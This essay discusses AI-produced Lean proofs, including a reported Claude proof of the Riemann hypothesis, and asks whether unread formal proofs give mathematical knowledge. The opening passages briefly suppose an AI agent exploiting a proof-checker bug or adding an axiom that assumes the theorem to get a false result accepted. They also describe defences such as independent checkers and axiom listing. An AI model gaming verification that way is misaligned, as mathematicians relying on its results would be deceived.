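Anyone who relies on this check has to trust the kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false theorem accepted, though Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked. One protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, as long as the usual axioms of set theory are sound.

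People also have to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use the same three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick a member from any collection that has one. The third lets Lean treat things as equal when mathematicians choose to count them as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. An AI could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the theorem, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

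Finally, the formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right but is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A different slip could produce a statement that is true but worthless. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would be easy to prove, because no such n exists. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

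### The four-colour theorem and the older debate

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of these. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be cut down to a smaller map that also needed five. But the first map was supposed to be the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

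People devised and understood this strategy, but nobody checked every case by hand. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes Haken's remark that the computer could print the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read through a whole proof and check it. The four-colour proof is unsurveyable, and he thought its computer part was more like an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose most brilliant member, Simon, starts to announce results, saying that he has verified the proof but that it is too long to include. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a method of proof. Tymoczko thought appeals to computers had the same form, although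 people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not what makes it one. That seems right, since a proof doesn't become invalid when its only reader dies. But it doesn't refute Tymoczko's main point, which is that people who haven't surveyed the proof need some other reason to believe it is valid, and their reason comes from experience with computers.

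Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematics is reliable because of a social process in which people come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*). They opposed the plan to prove computer programs correct because such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would read them and the social process would never begin.

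Readers do find errors. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. But a kernel is now much better than human readers at finding an invalid step in a very long proof. The argument is more convincing about what a kernel doesn't check, such as whether the statement is the right one and whether the method is useful elsewhere. People also came to trust the checkers through something like this social process, by using them, finding bugs and writing rival versions.

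In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko that computer proofs make mathematical knowledge depend on experiments. His paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" argues roughly as follows:

1. People are entitled to believe what a source presents to them as true if they understand it and have no good reason for doubt.
2. A computer that reports a theorem can be such a source, because people's reasoning lies behind what it does.
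3. A mathematician needs her eyes to read the report, but what she sees isn't her evidence for the theorem. In the same way, the look of the ink isn't a premise in a printed proof.
4. So she can know the theorem a priori, which means that her justification doesn't rest on experience, even if she can't follow the proof.

Mathematicians usually have reasons to doubt a surprising new theorem from an AI system. Proof checkers have had bugs, and people have announced many false proofs of famous conjectures. Burge could reply that tests only remove these doubts and leave the original entitlement in place. But if mathematicians wouldn't believe a result until someone had run the tests, it is more natural to count the tests as part of their justification, as Tymoczko would. Either way, a mathematician can know a theorem without following its proof, and nothing in her justification is alien.

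### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which contains information about all the prime numbers. He suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero all lie on one line, where the real part is ½. If he was right, the primes never stray far from their expected distribution.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It also proved a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions. The proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, with almost no comments. There was no accompanying paper, only a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge said in the note that he had not yet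 mastered large parts of the argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four grounds:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
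- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and others that people had written in different programming languages.

Checking the proof took much less time than reading it would. One independent checker finished in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A person also needs to read very little of it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

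The outline of the argument is not especially strange. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one difficult estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well:

1. **The estimate.** The proof constructs certain sums over the prime numbers up to x. It shows that over long stretches of x these sums never rise much above √x.
2. **From sums to zeros.** If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, it would make sums like these swing by amounts that grow like x^0.6. When x is a trillion, √x is 1 million but x^0.6 is nearly 16 million. The swings would eventually break the limit, so no zero can have a real part above ½.
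3. **Symmetry.** Zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. Since there are none above ½, there are none below it either, apart from the well-understood exceptions.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. To establish it, the proof links ingredients from many parts of number theory in chains whose length grows like √x.

### How long the proof is, and who has read it

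Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years:

17,000,000 lines × 10 seconds = 170,000,000 seconds

170,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds per working day ≈ 5,900 days

A version of the proof in ordinary prose ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge's note had said more than 250,000, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted a few days later that this figure was a joke. Alpöge also said that he had deliberately made the Lean version long, and that he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

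Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs.

Rewriting worked far better than deleting. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two new editions:

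| Edition | Lines of Lean | Time to read at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million | About 16 years |
| Readable, with explanations and a guide | About 300,000 | About 104 days |
| Compact | About 76,000 | About 26 days |

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this estimate relies on the 250,000-page figure, which was a joke. With the corrected figure, the same method gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because compact code probably needs more explanation per line.

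Nobody seems to have explained the whole proof yet. The fullest attempt is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about sums over primes, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it fully proves. On 30 November, McBurnett (2026) still described the original in *After the heroes* as code that no human had read through. A person reading at ten seconds a line who started the compact edition on the day it appeared would not finish until about 21 December.

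Landymore mentions another mathematician, who says he spent more than ten years on his own proof and released it early because of Anthropic's announcement. His proof has fewer than 1,000 pages. If it is correct, people may learn why the hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is almost as long

Length alone doesn't explain why people can't follow the Riemann proof. In August 2026 Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This proof has 13 million lines and would take more than 12 years to read at the same pace. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

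But mathematicians already understood the argument. Wiles published his corrected proof in 1995, in 129 pages, and Claude followed a simplified account of it by three other mathematicians. The proof supposes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses that solution to construct a curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then shows that a matching modular form of a very simple type would also have to exist. No form of that type exists, so there can't be a solution.

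Buzzard, who was leading a project to write a Lean proof of the same theorem, says in *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from Claude's version. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true. Anthropic says that the new part was the checking, and that formal proofs shouldn't replace explanations that people can read.

People can understand a theorem very well even if nobody has read its 13-million-line formal proof, because they have a shorter account of the main ideas and how they fit together. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and people are now trying to extract such an account from it.

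### Whether a correct proof is enough

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold what Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call the Standard View. On this view, an ordinary proof justifies a theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one, and a formal proof is enough by itself to justify the theorem. Hales seems sympathetic, since he most values the consistency and "unparalleled reliability" of mathematics.

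If the Standard View is right, the Riemann hypothesis is settled, and that has large consequences whether or not anyone understands the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", which they can now state without the condition.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want. Some failed proofs have been extremely valuable for their ideas, and a correct proof might contribute very little. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent their best concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

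This is a good argument about what makes proofs valuable, but it doesn't show that people need to understand a proof to know that a theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson go further and say that formal proofs are generally not what justifies mathematicians' beliefs. That may be true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians believed before Claude formalised it, but it can't be true of the Riemann hypothesis if the only accepted proof is a formal one that nobody has explained.

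De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make the stronger claim that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable to do their job, because a proof lets a person check a theorem without trusting anyone else. People who accept the original Riemann proof do have to trust others, such as the programmers who wrote the checkers. But so does a physicist who relies on a published theorem, or a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers well over 10,000 pages by many authors. The compact edition is short enough for a determined expert to check alone. If she checked all 76,000 lines and still couldn't explain the main idea, she would have the independence that De Toffoli and Duede want without understanding the proof.

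McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Both mathematicians can accept that the theorem is true and still think that most of the work remains to be done.

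Kallel and El Louadi are more worried about what AI systems have actually proved. They compare two of OpenAI's results from 2026. In May, a model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Five mathematicians published a short, readable version that same day, and others soon accepted it. In August, the company released ten more results with complete Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about whether one of these results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, meant what it was supposed to mean.

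The proofs in the August release came to 20.6 megabytes, but the statements that a person needed to read took up only 55.6 kilobytes. But these statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's. To judge the Connes result, someone would have to compare 22 new definitions with the standard ones, and very few people know both Lean and that branch of mathematics well enough. If the experts in a field could spare 1,000 hours a year and each statement took 50 hours to judge, they could judge 20 a year, no matter how many statements AI systems produced.

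Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could entirely take over checking whether a formal statement matches the original question. A computer can compare the two only if someone has already put the question into formal language, and a person then has to judge whether that version is right. Human judgement is therefore needed at some point, but people don't need to start again with every theorem. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because experts had already agreed on Mathlib's statement. But Buzzard reports that among the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October, 290 results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

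One solution is to build a larger stock of definitions that people have vetted. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large project of this kind but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Alien in kind or only unsurveyable

Gamburd arranges proofs on a staircase, with those that humans have followed least at the top. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is near the top. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean code, and as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read all of it. Gamburd expects the next step to be proofs that are "too alien" in their structure, with too many cases and connections "for any human mind to fathom in a single human life".

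These proofs are too long to read in a human lifetime, but a person with unlimited time and memory could go through any of them. Checking every step of a valid proof shows that the theorem is true, provided the axioms are, whereas checking a network's arithmetic shows only what its output is. The steps of a proof are themselves reasons, however many there are. So machine-written proofs, at least as justifications, are unsurveyable rather than alien in kind.

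A proof might be checkable and still depend on ideas that people can't grasp. This is less likely with a Lean proof than with a network's internal patterns, because the proof has to define every new concept in terms of earlier ones, going back to definitions that people can read. A definition might be enormous, and someone could know it without seeing the point of the concept. But it gives people something exact to study, which they don't have when a network just responds to a pattern.

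The Riemann proof also seems to use familiar mathematics. Alpöge traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, and says Claude had the decisive idea of how to imitate that method for ordinary whole numbers. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to that of a chess computer that searches much further ahead than people can. Zador is not a mathematician and used automatic text analysis to map the proof, so this account is fairly weak evidence. How familiar the mathematics is will be easier to judge when somebody can explain the estimate.

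Claude had learned from human mathematics, so we would expect it to use familiar materials. Gamburd describes a test by the mathematician Peter Sarnak that would remove this influence. A system would get only the statement of a famous conjecture that people have since proved, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the system to fail. If it succeeded, its proof would be a much better place to look for concepts that people lack.

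Within a week, Sernau's team removed more than 99% of the November proof's 17 million lines and kept the same result, so most of the original's length had nothing to do with why the theorem is true. That length was therefore poor evidence that the argument was beyond human reach. But Claude also helped with the rewriting, so the short editions don't show that any person understood the proof well enough to shorten it. Fewer lines can also make a proof harder to follow, which is why the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

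Rewriting will not always make a proof short enough to read. Suppose a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for mathematics in general, so no such formula exists. Some theorems that fit on one line must therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to read, unless mathematicians adopt new axioms. If a computer checked the proof of such a theorem, people could still know that the theorem was true, but nobody would ever go through all the steps.
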